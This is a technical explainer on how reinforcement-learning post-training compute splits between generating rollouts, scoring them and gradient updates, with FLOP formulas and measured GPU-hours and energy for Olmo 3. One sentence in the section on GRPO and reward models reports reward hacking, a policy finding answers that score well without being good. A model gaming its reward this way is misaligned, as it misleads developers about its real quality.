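# How rollouts, reward-model inference and gradient updates are counted in post-training compute, and what the counts say about selection pressure

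## What one step of reinforcement learning computes

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after its initial training on bulk text. A large part of it today is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A single figure for post-training compute combines all three activities, so it doesn't show how much compute went to each, or whether any part of it measures how hard the reward has pushed on the model. People often say that most of the compute goes to writing and scoring answers, and little to changing weights. Whether that is right depends partly on what they mean by compute.

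### Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, developers run a huge amount of existing text through the network and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Until recently this stage took most of the compute, as Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, and post-training used less, to fix style and behaviour.

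Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pre-training, but on different text. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The network predicts each token of a demonstration (the forward pass), the software calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and the optimiser adjusts the weights. As in pre-training, the text exists before training starts.

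Reinforcement learning starts from prompts without example answers, and the model being trained generates the answers itself. This model is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Each attempt is called a rollout and may be a single reply or a long sequence of tool calls and their results. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that this takes a lot of compute because the policy changes with every update, so the system must keep generating new rollouts, whereas it could reuse the examples in a fixed dataset.

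### Following one prompt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now the usual algorithm for reasoning models in published work. In this example, the policy first writes a group of eight rollouts for the same maths problem, whose answer is a known number. Groups of 8 or 16 are typical, according to *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026); *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens each.

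Scoring comes next and includes everything the system does to assign a reward to a rollout. In this example, a short program compares the final number with the correct answer and returns 1 or 0. For a coding problem, the system would run the code in an isolated environment and base the reward on how many tests pass.

The system then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than expected, and GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation:

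advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so training also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution.

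If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In such a zero-gradient group, the policy uses its full generation budget on the problem, but the reward contributes nothing to the update. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO that Wolfe describes, discards groups in which every answer is correct and samples new prompts until the batch is full.

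The trained fraction, the share of generated tokens that later go into a gradient update, can be well below one, and dropping a finished rollout does not recover the compute used to generate it. Chen and colleagues trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks that were too easy for it, and on average 55% of the problems had a perfect group. In another of their runs, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it launched, mostly because it started more than it needed and dropped the unfinished or failed ones as soon as it had enough. Some of those were only partly written, so the share of tokens discarded may not be 60%. *BroRL* (2025) counted 41% of samples as useful for training with 16 rollouts per prompt, and 62% with 512.

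The surviving rollouts go through the policy a second time, as training text. A forward pass computes the probability of each token, and a backward pass computes the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The advantage multiplies this direction, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The optimiser then adjusts the weights. The forward pass, backward pass and optimiser step make up the gradient update.

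The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated it. Once updates have moved this ratio in the desired direction by more than a set margin, often 20%, the token's gradient from the reward becomes zero. The processor still does the arithmetic for that token's reward term, but the result doesn't change the weights. This cutoff matters mainly when a system takes several optimiser steps on one batch. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four steps as common practice, and *DeepSeekMath* used one. After these steps, the system copies the new weights to the machines that generate text, and the next batch begins.

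### Which models run, and when

GRPO with a checking program needs close to the least computation of any reinforcement learning step. The older method, which made reinforcement learning from human feedback well known, uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and needs four models. *ReaL* (2024) breaks one PPO iteration into six calls: one to generate text with the policy, one each to process that text with the reward, reference and value models, and then one each to train the policy and value models.

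The reward model stands in for a human judge. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to a prompt, trained a model to predict the preferred one, and used its output as the reward. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy, used to penalize the current policy for drifting too far from it. The penalty is based on the KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities. The value model predicts, token by token, how much reward is still to come, and PPO measures advantages against that prediction. The value model is hard to train because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group average instead.

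| Point in the step | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with a rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rollouts | Policy | Policy |
| Assigning rewards | Reward model reads each rollout | A program checks each rollout |
| Measuring drift | Reference model reads each rollout | Reference model reads each rollout, or nothing runs |
| Computing advantages | Value model reads each rollout | Arithmetic on the group's rewards |
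| Changing weights | Policy and value model | Policy |

According to Wolfe, GRPO does not remove the reward model as well, though people often think it does. *DeepSeekMath* itself used a trained reward model, built on a 7-billion-parameter base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later made the pairing of GRPO with rule-based rewards famous. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoided neural reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good. They brought preference models back in the final stage of DeepSeek-R1, for helpfulness and safety. So one developer's "reinforcement learning" can include a good deal of reward-model compute in one stage and none in another.

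The value and reward models need not be the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* describes the value model as typically about as large as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute, and initialized the value model from it. A pass through that reward model takes a small fraction of the compute of a pass through the policy. If the policy were small and the judge large, the pass through the judge would take much more compute than the pass through the policy.

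The reference model is optional too. Lambert notes that many adaptations of this code for reasoning tasks switch off the drift penalty. When the reference model does run, papers count its compute under different headings, so two teams could run the same job and report different splits. *HybridFlow* (2024) places it in a preparation stage with the reward and value models, *CTRL* (2026) treats it as part of the learner's work, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) lists it separately.

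### FLOPs, GPU-hours and energy

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For most purposes, the model's size and the number of tokens are enough to calculate how many FLOPs a job needs.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour. It is the compute unit closest to what is billed, since an idle processor costs as much to reserve as a busy one. Converting GPU-hours to FLOPs depends on utilisation, the fraction of the processor's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on an Nvidia B300, whose peak is 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second. At that utilisation, a GPU-hour yields about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs.

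(The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display is something else. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns that it can stay high while arithmetic utilisation falls, because a processor waiting for data still looks occupied.)

Energy, in joules or kilowatt-hours, is power multiplied by time. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that, on small devices such as a laptop graphics chip, average power stayed constant across inputs, while generating a token took about ten times as long as reading one. If power is roughly constant, energy follows time rather than FLOPs. Data-centre hardware may behave differently, so this result is only a reason to measure energy separately.

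### Why writing is slow and reading is fast

These units matter more because generation and training run at different utilisation. The difference arises because a model has to generate token 100 before it can start on token 101. For each new token, the processor has to fetch all the weights in use from memory, and for a single sequence it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at one or two FLOPs per byte fetched. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 needs about 590 FLOPs per byte, at 8-bit precision, to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. A single sequence would therefore use well under 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Engineers call a workload memory-bound when memory speed limits it, as it does here, and compute-bound when arithmetic speed does.

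The standard remedy is to generate many rollouts at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to "one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders". This helps a lot, but only with the weights. Each rollout also keeps a store of its own earlier tokens, which grows as the rollout gets longer. The processor rereads that store at every step, and no other rollout can share it.

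Liu calculates that generating 64 sequences at once on a 671-billion-parameter model takes about 11 FLOPs per byte. An Nvidia H20 has high memory bandwidth but low arithmetic throughput, so it needs only 74 FLOPs per byte to reach peak arithmetic. On that chip, generation would reach 12% of peak arithmetic while using 80% of the memory bandwidth. The same calculation for an H100 gives about 1.5% of peak arithmetic. These figures are calculated from data sheets, not measured, but they show that low utilisation in generation comes mostly from the workload, not from bad software.

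Unlike generation, training can process all of a rollout's tokens in parallel because the whole rollout already exists. Each weight the processor fetches is therefore used for thousands of tokens. The reward, reference and value models also read finished text, so they can process it in parallel too. A judge model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has to generate its output one token at a time, as the policy does.

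In reinforcement learning, rollouts finish at different times. As the short ones end, the batch shrinks and each read of the model's weights from memory generates tokens for fewer sequences, until the whole batch is waiting for a few long rollouts. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-database-query task in which 99% of responses were under about 1,400 tokens and the longest ran to 15,000. Across four combinations of task and hardware, in systems where training waits for the last rollout, processors sat idle for 13% to 30% of all GPU-hours, and shrinking batches wasted another 2.5% to 10%. *RL in the Wild* (2025) recorded one processor at zero activity late in the rollout phase while another was still generating tokens.

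Training also runs well below full utilisation, so its contrast with generation is easy to overstate. Pre-training in the Beam report ran at 21% utilisation, and the trainer in Chen and colleagues' Qwen run reached only 10.5%, after they had traded some of its efficiency for faster generation. Training is compute-bound in principle, but real systems lose time to communication and to waiting for rollouts. Still, where generation runs at a much lower utilisation than training, it can take most of the GPU-hours while doing a minority of the arithmetic.

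### Where the reward acts

None of these units measures the effect of the reward. As a working definition, selection pressure is how strongly the reward shifts probability from some of the policy's answers to others. In the step above, that shift happens where the advantage multiplies the gradient. Generation supplies the answers, and scoring supplies the rewards used to compute the advantage.

If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, the reward moves the policy noticeably towards that solution. If all eight are correct, the reward doesn't move the policy, even though writing and checking the rollouts takes about the same compute, given similar lengths. The size of the optimiser's step also matters. Doubling the learning rate makes each update larger without adding any FLOPs. Selection pressure can therefore change within one step while compute stays the same. Over a run of thousands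 of steps, the two might still rise together, since more steps use more compute and give the reward more chances to move the policy.

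## Counting operations for generation, scoring and updates

Researchers usually estimate, rather than measure, how a run's FLOPs divide among generation, scoring and updates. They multiply a model's parameter count by the number of tokens and by a constant, which is 2 for tokens the model processes or generates and 6 for tokens it trains on. Most published splits depend on these constants and on which tokens and models researchers include.

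### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOPs per token. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs. The second result is needed to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to an appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper. The backward pass therefore needs about 4N FLOPs per token, and a full training pass needs about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the same rule, often written as 6ND, where D is the number of tokens.

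Generation also takes about 2N FLOPs per token, because the system stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and processes each new token only once. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs, and training on it takes 4.8 × 10^13. Scoring the answer with a reward model of R parameters adds 2R FLOPs per token.

### What the rule leaves out

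The largest omission for long answers is attention, the operation that combines each token with the ones before it. Its cost per token grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws* puts the extra forward cost at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token. A standard model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention adds a fraction of roughly

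context length / (12 × width)

to the 2N. For a model with a width of 4,096, a text of 4,096 tokens adds 8%, and a text of 32,768 tokens adds 67%. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it was typically under 10% of the total, which is no longer a safe assumption for reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens. The omission does much less harm to the split than to the total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the attention term and still takes the backward pass as twice the forward pass, so the same correction multiplies both generation and updates, and it cancels if the two cover the same texts.

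Repeated prompt processing adds to the generation count but not to the training count. If an agent takes 20 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript has 20,000 tokens, which the trainer processes once. If the generating system reprocesses the whole history at every turn, it handles 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, over ten times as many. A system that stores its results between turns avoids nearly all of this reprocessing.

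Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so N must count only the weights each token uses. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token needs about 20 billion FLOPs to read a token, not 200 billion. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applies the simple rule to its Qwen3 models because they are dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights outside the embedding tables. Using the total number of weights for a mixture-of-experts policy inflates the generation and update counts by the same factor, but it distorts the split once the total includes a reward model of a different design.

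Many trainers also save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. Full recomputation adds another 2N, bringing the update to 8N. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) leaves out recomputation, optimiser arithmetic, communication and data loading because they are common to all the training methods it compares. Leaving out recomputation is reasonable for comparing those methods, but not for comparing generation with updates, since it adds only to updates.

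LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, lowers the count instead. The backward pass skips computing gradients for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the 6N. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes a smaller saving and counts a LoRA update as a little over 85% of the compute of a full update.

### One update for every rollout

In the simplest case, the policy generates a group of solutions, a short program checks them, and the trainer uses each solution once. For a policy with N parameters, each token takes about 2N FLOPs to generate and 6N to train on, and the checking program adds almost nothing. Sampling and scoring therefore use about 25% of the FLOPs and updates use 75%, even if generation takes most of the GPU-hours.

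*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) uses this count, 8ND per rollout, to compare training recipes for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The recipe that uses the least compute starts with supervised fine-tuning, making three passes over 46,000 written solutions, which takes 2.43 × 10^19 FLOPs. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning then take 1.20 × 10^19. Generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning FLOPs, or about 8% of the recipe's post-training total. This share falls as a developer counts more supervised fine-tuning as post-training.

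The 8ND count assumes that the trainer processes every rollout, including those that carry no signal. In that recipe, the policy already earned more than 80% of the available reward when reinforcement learning began, so it probably solved some problems on all eight attempts. The count still includes 6N per token for those rollouts.

Adding a reference model reduces the update's share of compute, but the update still takes at least half in these counts. *Understanding Reasoning* counts 2N for generation, 2N for the reference model's pass and 6N for the update, so the update takes 60% of the 10N total. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also counts 10N, or 12N if the system runs a separate forward pass to get the token probabilities under the weights that generated the rollout. That extra pass lowers the update's share to 50%. The update needs those probabilities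 for its clipping ratio, but with a single optimiser step per batch it can take them from its own forward pass.

The same paper compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which need no backward pass. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, generate answers with each altered copy, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. This takes 2N FLOPs per token, almost all of them for generation. The evolution-strategies runs used 90,000 rollouts each and the GRPO run used 19,200, but GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many FLOPs because it used five times as many per token and its rollouts were longer. The number of rollouts is therefore a poor guide to FLOPs, and a reward can reshape a model with almost no FLOPs counted as updates.

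Readers also cannot tell which method was used from a total of 8ND. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts 8ND for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on existing pairs of better and worse answers. The extra 2ND is the reference model's forward pass, and the total includes no generation.

### Writing more than the trainer uses

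Generation's share rises when the policy writes tokens that never reach the trainer. If k is the trained fraction, each generated token costs 2N to write and 6kN, on average, in updates. N cancels, and generation's share is

2 / (2 + 6k)

Generation takes 25% of the FLOPs at k = 1, 50% at k = 1/3 and 77% at k = 1/10. If scoring takes no compute and there is one training pass, most FLOPs go to generation only when the system discards more than two thirds of the tokens it generates.

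Training on rollouts more than once lowers generation's share of compute. With two training passes over every token, the share is 2/14, or 14%. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) saves rollouts and trains on them again later. It compares this method with ordinary GRPO at equal "learner FLOPs", the FLOPs used for updates alone. Because the replay method has generated fewer tokens at that point, the two runs differ in total compute.

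How small does k get in practice? Much of the answer depends on zero-gradient groups. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, a group of n attempts is all correct or all wrong with probability

p^n + (1 − p)^n

In groups of eight, the probability that all rollouts succeed or all fail is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.01. If the trainer drops those groups and rollouts have similar lengths, generation's share is 25% at p = 0.5, 37% at p = 0.9 and 81% at p = 0.01. The split can therefore change as the policy improves, even if the algorithm stays the same.

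Dropping such groups saves compute but makes sampling a larger share of the total. In the GLM-5 run that Chen and colleagues described, 55% of problems had a perfect group. If the other 45% are useful and all rollouts are equally long, a trainer that processes everything uses 8N FLOPs per generated token, or about 17.8N per useful token. A trainer that drops the perfect groups uses 2N / 0.45 for generation and 6N for the update, or about 10.4N per useful token. Dropping them therefore cuts FLOPs by 41% and raises generation's share from 25% to 43%, even though the reward supplies the same signal in both cases.

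On very hard problems, nearly all the compute goes to generating failed attempts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts, so most groups are zero-gradient groups. One way to get a training signal is to sample until a correct solution appears, which takes 1/p attempts on average. If p is 1 in 500, finding the solution takes about 1,000N FLOPs per token of the solution and training on it once takes 6N, so generation accounts for 99.4% of the total.

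That sampling can be done just once. Setlur and colleagues save each solution they find, give the policy the opening of that solution, and train it only on the continuation it writes. Their method reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, even counting the initial sampling. The reported compute for a later run that starts from saved solutions would include very little of the sampling that produced them, unless its developers added the earlier FLOPs to the count.

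*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) reports the published case closest to the common statement. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter model as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, with 16 rollouts per task. Over 50 batches, the run generated 2.49 billion tokens and trained on 0.108 billion. The paper uses the same formula, 2N FLOPs per generated token and 6N per trained token, which puts generation at 89% of the FLOPs.

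Trained tokens there are only about 4% of generated tokens. Between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch survived the filter, so dropped groups explain at most a factor of 2.5, while the gap is a factor of 23. But "generated" in their count includes every token the model read as well as those it wrote. The rest of the gap is probably the agent's history, counted again at each turn as in the 20-turn example above. If the generating system had kept its stored results between turns, it would not have repeated that computation, and the true share might be between 25% and 45%. Their total also covers only the policy and leaves out the FLOPs of GPT-4o mini, the language model that simulated the customer.

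To save some of this compute, Gill and colleagues then trained a small predictor to guess from a partial transcript whether a rollout would succeed. When the predictor's confidence was high enough, they stopped the rollout and used the guess as the reward. One setting cut total FLOPs by 47.3%. The agent trained this way passed 31.9% of test tasks, against 35.0% with normal training and 20.8% before any training. The two trained results are within one standard deviation of each other, so the loss may be small or zero. Nearly half of the compute in normal training therefore contributed at most about a fifth of the improvement.

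### Large judges, small judges and PPO

Best-of-n training is the clearest case in which generation and scoring use most of the compute. Suppose the policy generates 16 answers of equal length, a reward model of the same size scores all of them, and the trainer updates the policy on only the highest-scoring one. Generation takes 16 × 2 = 32 parts, scoring takes another 32, and the update takes 6. Generation and scoring therefore account for 64 of 70 parts, or 91%. If a program did the scoring with negligible compute, generation alone would account for 32 of 38 parts, or 84%.

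With the same 16 answers and the same reward model, GRPO would train on all 16, losers included. The bill would be 32 + 32 + 96 = 160 parts, with 60% in updates. Total FLOPs more than double, but the choice of which answers to train on accounts for all of the difference. (How far either method moves the policy is a separate calculation.)

When the trainer uses every rollout once, generation and scoring take 2N + 2R operations per token and the update takes 6N. Generation and scoring therefore take the larger share only if the judge is more than twice the size of the policy (R > 2N). This assumes the judge reads each rollout and returns a number. A judge that writes out its reasoning first uses another 2R operations for each token it writes.

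*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown that shows how much depends on including the judge. The method computes a gradient for every candidate training problem and keeps the quarter whose gradients agree best with the gradient on a small trusted set. Each round uses 2.6 × 10^18 FLOPs for the candidates' rollouts, 7.9 × 10^18 for their gradients, 0.3 × 10^18 for the trusted set's gradient and 16 × 10^18 for the reinforcement learning update. Generation is therefore about 10% of the total.

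The list has no entry for generating the update's own rollouts, 128 for each of 1,280 problems, or the trusted set's rollouts. Adding these at 2N per token brings generation to 25% of the compute, the same as in the simplest case, because every rollout then has one generation pass and one gradient pass. The list also omits the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which graded all the answers and has 72 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 to 8 billion for the policies. If it read an 8-billion-parameter policy's answers in full, it would add 18N per token to the 8N already counted, and the gradient passes' share would drop from 75% to 23%. It may have read much less, for instance only the final answers, so the real share could be anywhere between 23% and 75%.

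About 31% of the FLOPs that Yang and colleagues list go to computing gradients that are used only to rank problems and never change a weight directly. The 6N rule therefore gives the FLOPs needed to compute a gradient, whether or not the developer uses it to update the weights.

PPO is harder to summarise because it runs four models: the policy, reward, reference and value models. If each has N parameters, generation takes 2N per token, a forward pass over the rollout takes 2N for each of the other three models, and a separate pass to compute the old token probabilities takes another 2N. That makes 10N before any training. One epoch, or training pass over the batch, then takes 6N each for the policy and value models, so updates account for 12N of the 22N total, or about 55%.

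With four epochs, updates take 48N operations, or 83% of the total, while the passes before training take the same 10N. If instead the reward model is a tenth of the policy's size and there is one epoch, the passes before training fall to 8.2N and updates make up 59% of the total. In the largest InstructGPT run, the policy has 175 billion parameters and the reward and value models have 6 billion each. At those sizes, the passes before training take about 6.1N and one epoch of updates takes about 6.2N. Shrinking the value model saves more operations in the updates than in the earlier passes, because the updates train that model and the earlier passes only run it.

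Even these figures are too favorable to the common statement, because only part of the 10N is sampling or scoring in the narrow sense. Generation and the reward model take 2N each, together 18% of the 22N in a one-epoch run. The value model and the old-probability pass prepare the update. The reference model could count as either scoring or preparation, because many systems subtract its drift penalty from the reward.

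### When one training example takes a search

Gradient updates make up very little of the count when the system does a lot of work to evaluate or improve each example. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas for solving maths problems. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model wrote solutions based on those ideas, and the small model's reward depended on how many of the solutions were correct. For each problem, the small model wrote 8 lists of ideas, and the large model wrote 128 solutions for each list. Each problem therefore required 1,024 solutions and 1,024 calls to a 32-billion-parameter judge before the trainer computed any gradient.

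Labiad and colleagues give average lengths of about 820 tokens for a solution and 1,080 for a list of ideas with its prompt. The solutions for one problem take about 5.5 × 10^16 FLOPs by the 2N rule, and training on the eight lists takes about 3.9 × 10^14 by the 6N rule. The solutions therefore take about 140 times as much compute as the update, even without counting the judge. Solutions and judging also take about 94% of the step time. Although the large model is generating text, nearly all of this compute is scoring, because its solutions are used only to grade the small model's ideas.

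The update still improved results. On problems that the large model had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts, it solved 28.9% within 128 new attempts when it used the small model's ideas from before training, and 39.2% when it used the ideas from after training.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has the most lopsided split in this group and predates language-model reasoning. It learned by playing against itself. For each move, a tree search used the network to explore possible continuations and find a better move, which the network then trained to predict. Erben and colleagues put the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs per move and the training at about 1 × 10^11, so updates took 0.2% of the total. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 540, which is nearer to three. By the 2-to-6 rule, that ratio corresponds to about 1,600 forward passes of the network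 per move.

A FLOP count puts AlphaGo Zero's search in the same category as discarded rollouts from a zero-gradient group. Those rollouts don't change the weights, whereas the search determined the answer that the network trained on.

The table shows the percentage breakdown of each case's FLOPs. "Other passes" covers reward, judge, reference and value models, and any separate pass for old token probabilities. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

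| Case | Generation | Other passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, program as judge, every rollout used once | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| The same with a reference model | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| The same with a reference model and an old-probability pass | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| GRPO, one third of tokens trained | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| GRPO, one tenth of tokens trained | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Best-of-16, equal-sized reward model, training on the winner | 46 | 46 | 9 |
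| PPO, four equal-sized models, one epoch | 9 | 36 | 55 |
| PPO, four equal-sized models, four epochs | 3 | 14 | 83 |
| PPO, reward model a tenth of the size, one epoch | 10 | 31 | 59 |
| Problem selection by gradient (Yang and colleagues), as published | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| The same with the missing rollouts, and a 72-billion-parameter judge reading an 8-billion-parameter policy's full answers | 8 | 69 | 23 |
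| Customer-service agent (Gill and colleagues), as published | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| Idea generator with a frozen solver (Labiad and colleagues), without the judge | 0.2 | 99 | 0.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, per move (Erben and colleagues) | 99.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

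## Measured training runs in GPU-hours and energy

A GRPO run that uses every rollout once spends a quarter of its arithmetic on generation, if generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it takes 6N. Developers who time their runs or meter their power usually find that generation takes a much larger share of the time or energy. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers divided the processors between generation and training, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours and energy of each training stage.

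### Generators and trainers in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with no reference model and discarded zero-gradient groups. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768.

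Generation and training ran at the same time on separate machines. For the 32B Think model, 20 nodes generated rollouts and 8 trained on them, with eight Nvidia H100s per node, so generation had 71% of the GPUs. The training nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The 7B model used 7 nodes for generation and 2 for training, which gave generation 78%.

After allowing for the time trainers spend waiting, Ettinger and colleagues say they used about 14 times as much compute for generation as for training on the 7B model, and about 5 times as much on the 32B model. The 14 follows from the node counts if the trainers work a quarter of the time, since 7/2 × 4 = 14. The same calculation for the 32B model gives 20/8 × 4 = 10, and they don't explain the difference. A ratio of 5 would be right if the trainers worked half the time. In a run that they call broadly representative, training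 took 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step, or an eighth of the time, which would make the 32B ratio 20 to 1.

Generation's share for the 32B model is 71% if every reserved GPU-hour counts, 83% at 5 to 1, 91% at 10 to 1 and 95% at 20 to 1. Nearly all of that spread comes from how one counts idle processors. Only the 71% figure is a share of GPU-hours in the usual sense, which includes idle time.

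Some of the trainer's waiting was deliberate, because generation was the bottleneck. Ettinger and colleagues gave the trainer roughly the minimum number of GPUs needed to hold the model in memory and did not try to make it fast. Much of the trainer's GPU time therefore went to holding the model in memory, and the team suspects a better arrangement existed for the 32B model.

Neither figure includes much scoring. Programs checked the maths, coding and instruction-following answers, and the coding tests ran on a cloud service outside the training cluster. A judge model, Qwen3 32B, graded the chat answers, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. In the energy study, the ratio of generator to trainer hours for the 32B model is exactly 2.5 to 1, the same as the ratio of nodes, so both counts probably leave out the judge's processors. The omission is likely small, because a judge as large as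 the policy that read a fifth of all rollouts in full would add about 0.4N FLOPs per token to the 8N for generation and updates. Olmo 3 is good evidence that sampling takes most of the GPU-hours, but provides little evidence of how many GPU-hours scoring takes.

### Energy at each stage

Morrison and colleagues recorded each GPU's power draw at intervals of less than a second. To estimate what the whole data centre used, they multiplied the GPU figure by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and the network (a factor from the research group Epoch AI) and by 1.2 to cover cooling and other building overheads. The table shows their results for the 32B Think model. The last column gives the average draw of one GPU, with both factors divided out.

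| Stage | GPU-hours | Data-centre energy (MWh) | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 1,423 | 649 |
| Mid-training on selected data, two runs | 29,058 | 41 | 668 |
| Long-context training | 23,497 | 27 | 541 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, two runs | 18,070 | 25 | 659 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 661 | 0.5 | 362 |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer | 27,400 | 12 | 212 |
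| Reinforcement learning, generator | 68,500 | 86 | 600 |

Generation took 87% of the energy in the last three rows, which cover the stages specific to the Think model. It used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as the trainer, and each of its GPUs drew nearly three times as much power because the trainer's GPUs were mostly waiting. For the 32B Instruct model, the generator and trainer each used 2,853 GPU-hours, but the generator used 4.7 times as much energy because of the difference in power draw. Generation was therefore 50% of that model's reinforcement learning by GPU-hours and 82% by energy.

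The 87% share for generation seems to rest partly on an estimate, although the method suggests it was measured. In all four of the study's reinforcement learning runs, the generator's energy equals 600 watts times its GPU-hours times the two overhead factors, to within rounding, while the trainers' figures vary from 129 to 218 watts. Morrison and colleagues call the 600 watts "estimated", and they appear to have applied it to every generator. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off, because generation would still use 82% of the energy at 400 watts.

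The factor of 1.74 is also questionable. It scales the power drawn by a server's other parts in proportion to the power drawn by its GPUs, but fans, memory and network cards keep drawing power while a GPU waits. If those parts used the same amount in every server, generation's share would be about 79%.

In the same table, post-training the 32B Think model used 98 MWh, 17 times the 5.7 MWh used for the 32B Instruct model. Think used more energy because it had longer rollouts and more training steps. Its trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct. These energy figures exclude supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, because both models start from it and Morrison and colleagues count it as part of the shared base. The 17-fold ratio therefore applies when that base already exists. Building either model from the pre-trained model would include the full energy of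 the fine-tuning stage, bringing the totals to 123 MWh for Think and 31 MWh for Instruct, a 4-fold difference.

### One run in three units

The 18.7 billion tokens also give an estimate in FLOPs. At 8N per token, a 32-billion-parameter policy needs

8 × 32 × 10^9 × 18.7 × 10^9 ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOPs

Generation takes 1.2 × 10^21 of this and updates take 3.6 × 10^21. This split assumes that the system trained on every token it generated, but it discarded some, those in zero-gradient groups. If it had generated three tokens for each one it trained on, as DAPO does when it oversamples, generation's share would be 50%.

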